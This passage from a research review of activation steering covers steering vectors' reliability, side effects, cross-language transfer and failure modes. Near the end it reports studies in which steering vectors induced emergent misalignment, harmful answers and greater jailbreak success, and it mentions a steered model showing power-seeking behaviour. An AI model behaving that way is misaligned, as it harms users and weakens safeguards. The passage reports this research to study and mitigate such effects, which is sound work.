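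The other is separability, or how little the examples with and without the behaviour overlap along the vector. If they overlap heavily, the vector is a poor measure of whether the behaviour is present, and moving activations along it is less likely to produce the behaviour.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to fix an unreliable vector. Braun argues that some behaviours are hard to steer because they don't correspond to a single straight direction, which fits Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that one vector can't reproduce everything a prompt does.

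*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts steering on a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely next token isn't the target. The hidden state had a negative component along the steering vector in 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for those prompts. A simpler possibility is that these prompts start further from the target and need stronger steering.

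In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small changes in its hidden states, so edits had unpredictable effects. Stronger edits are unlikely to help in these cases. The percentages are rough because the clustering method used to identify the types of failure separated them only moderately well.

### Losses in language, ability and safety

Studies of steering often check only one or two side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured 11, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench concepts. For an overall score, they divided the loss on each measure, relative to the uncontrolled model, by that measure's full range, then averaged the results.

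On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused a larger average loss. Heyman and Vandeputte's edit at all layers beats prompting on AxBench's own score, but on the larger model it lowered the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range while raising concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2.

The average weights every measure equally, and the ranking of methods varied between measures. A developer who cares only about mathematics might rank them differently.

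The researchers also tested whether methods developed on English prompts worked in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages, all on a two-point scale, for Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
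| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

In the other languages, the difference-of-means vector added as much of the concept as it did in English, but did more than twice the damage. A test that measured only the concept would have made the transfer look perfect.

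Weak steering sometimes improved measures that it wasn't meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains. If edits caused only general disruption, the vector's direction shouldn't matter, so the gains probably came from overlap between the steered concept and other behaviours.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering toward behaviour A could increase B, while steering toward B reduced A. Similarity between vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry, and it explained at most 23% of the side effects. The paper offers a method that ranks likely side effects before anyone applies the vector.

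Activation edits can also make a model less safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built vectors from models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code. When they added these vectors to the original models, the models gave harmful answers in unrelated areas. Stronger steering increased the harm at first, then reduced it as the text became incoherent.

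Those vectors came from unsafe training, so they don't show that a vector for a harmless purpose would have the same effect. But according to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as producing JSON, made jailbreaks more successful.

Steering can also reduce misalignment. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, after which 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering with an honesty vector taken from the model before fine-tuning lowered the rate to 24.2% with the target edit and 20.8% with the mirror edit.

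### How failed prompts and failed edits differ

When a prompt fails, the model usually still writes fluent text but ignores the instruction. Many of the reasoning traces that broke their rules in ReasonIF and CoT-Control were otherwise good. Prompts can also do harm, especially when they ask for something unrelated to the task. In Bao and colleagues' tests, prompting a model to include a concept lowered its mathematics accuracy, though by far less than applying a vector to every token did.

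If the vector is too weak or wrong for the input, a failed edit can look like a failed prompt. An edit can also produce repetitive text, or a fluent answer with faulty reasoning. The model that overlooked the price of the pizza showed the intended power-seeking behaviour, so its response would have passed a check for that behaviour alone. To find this kind of damage, a developer has to run the same tasks without the edit and compare the results.

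Removing the edit doesn't repair text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B off-topic openings to continue, it explicitly restarted in at most 13.5% of cases. If an edit introduces a mistake early in a long reasoning trace, the model may keep building on that mistake after someone removes the edit.
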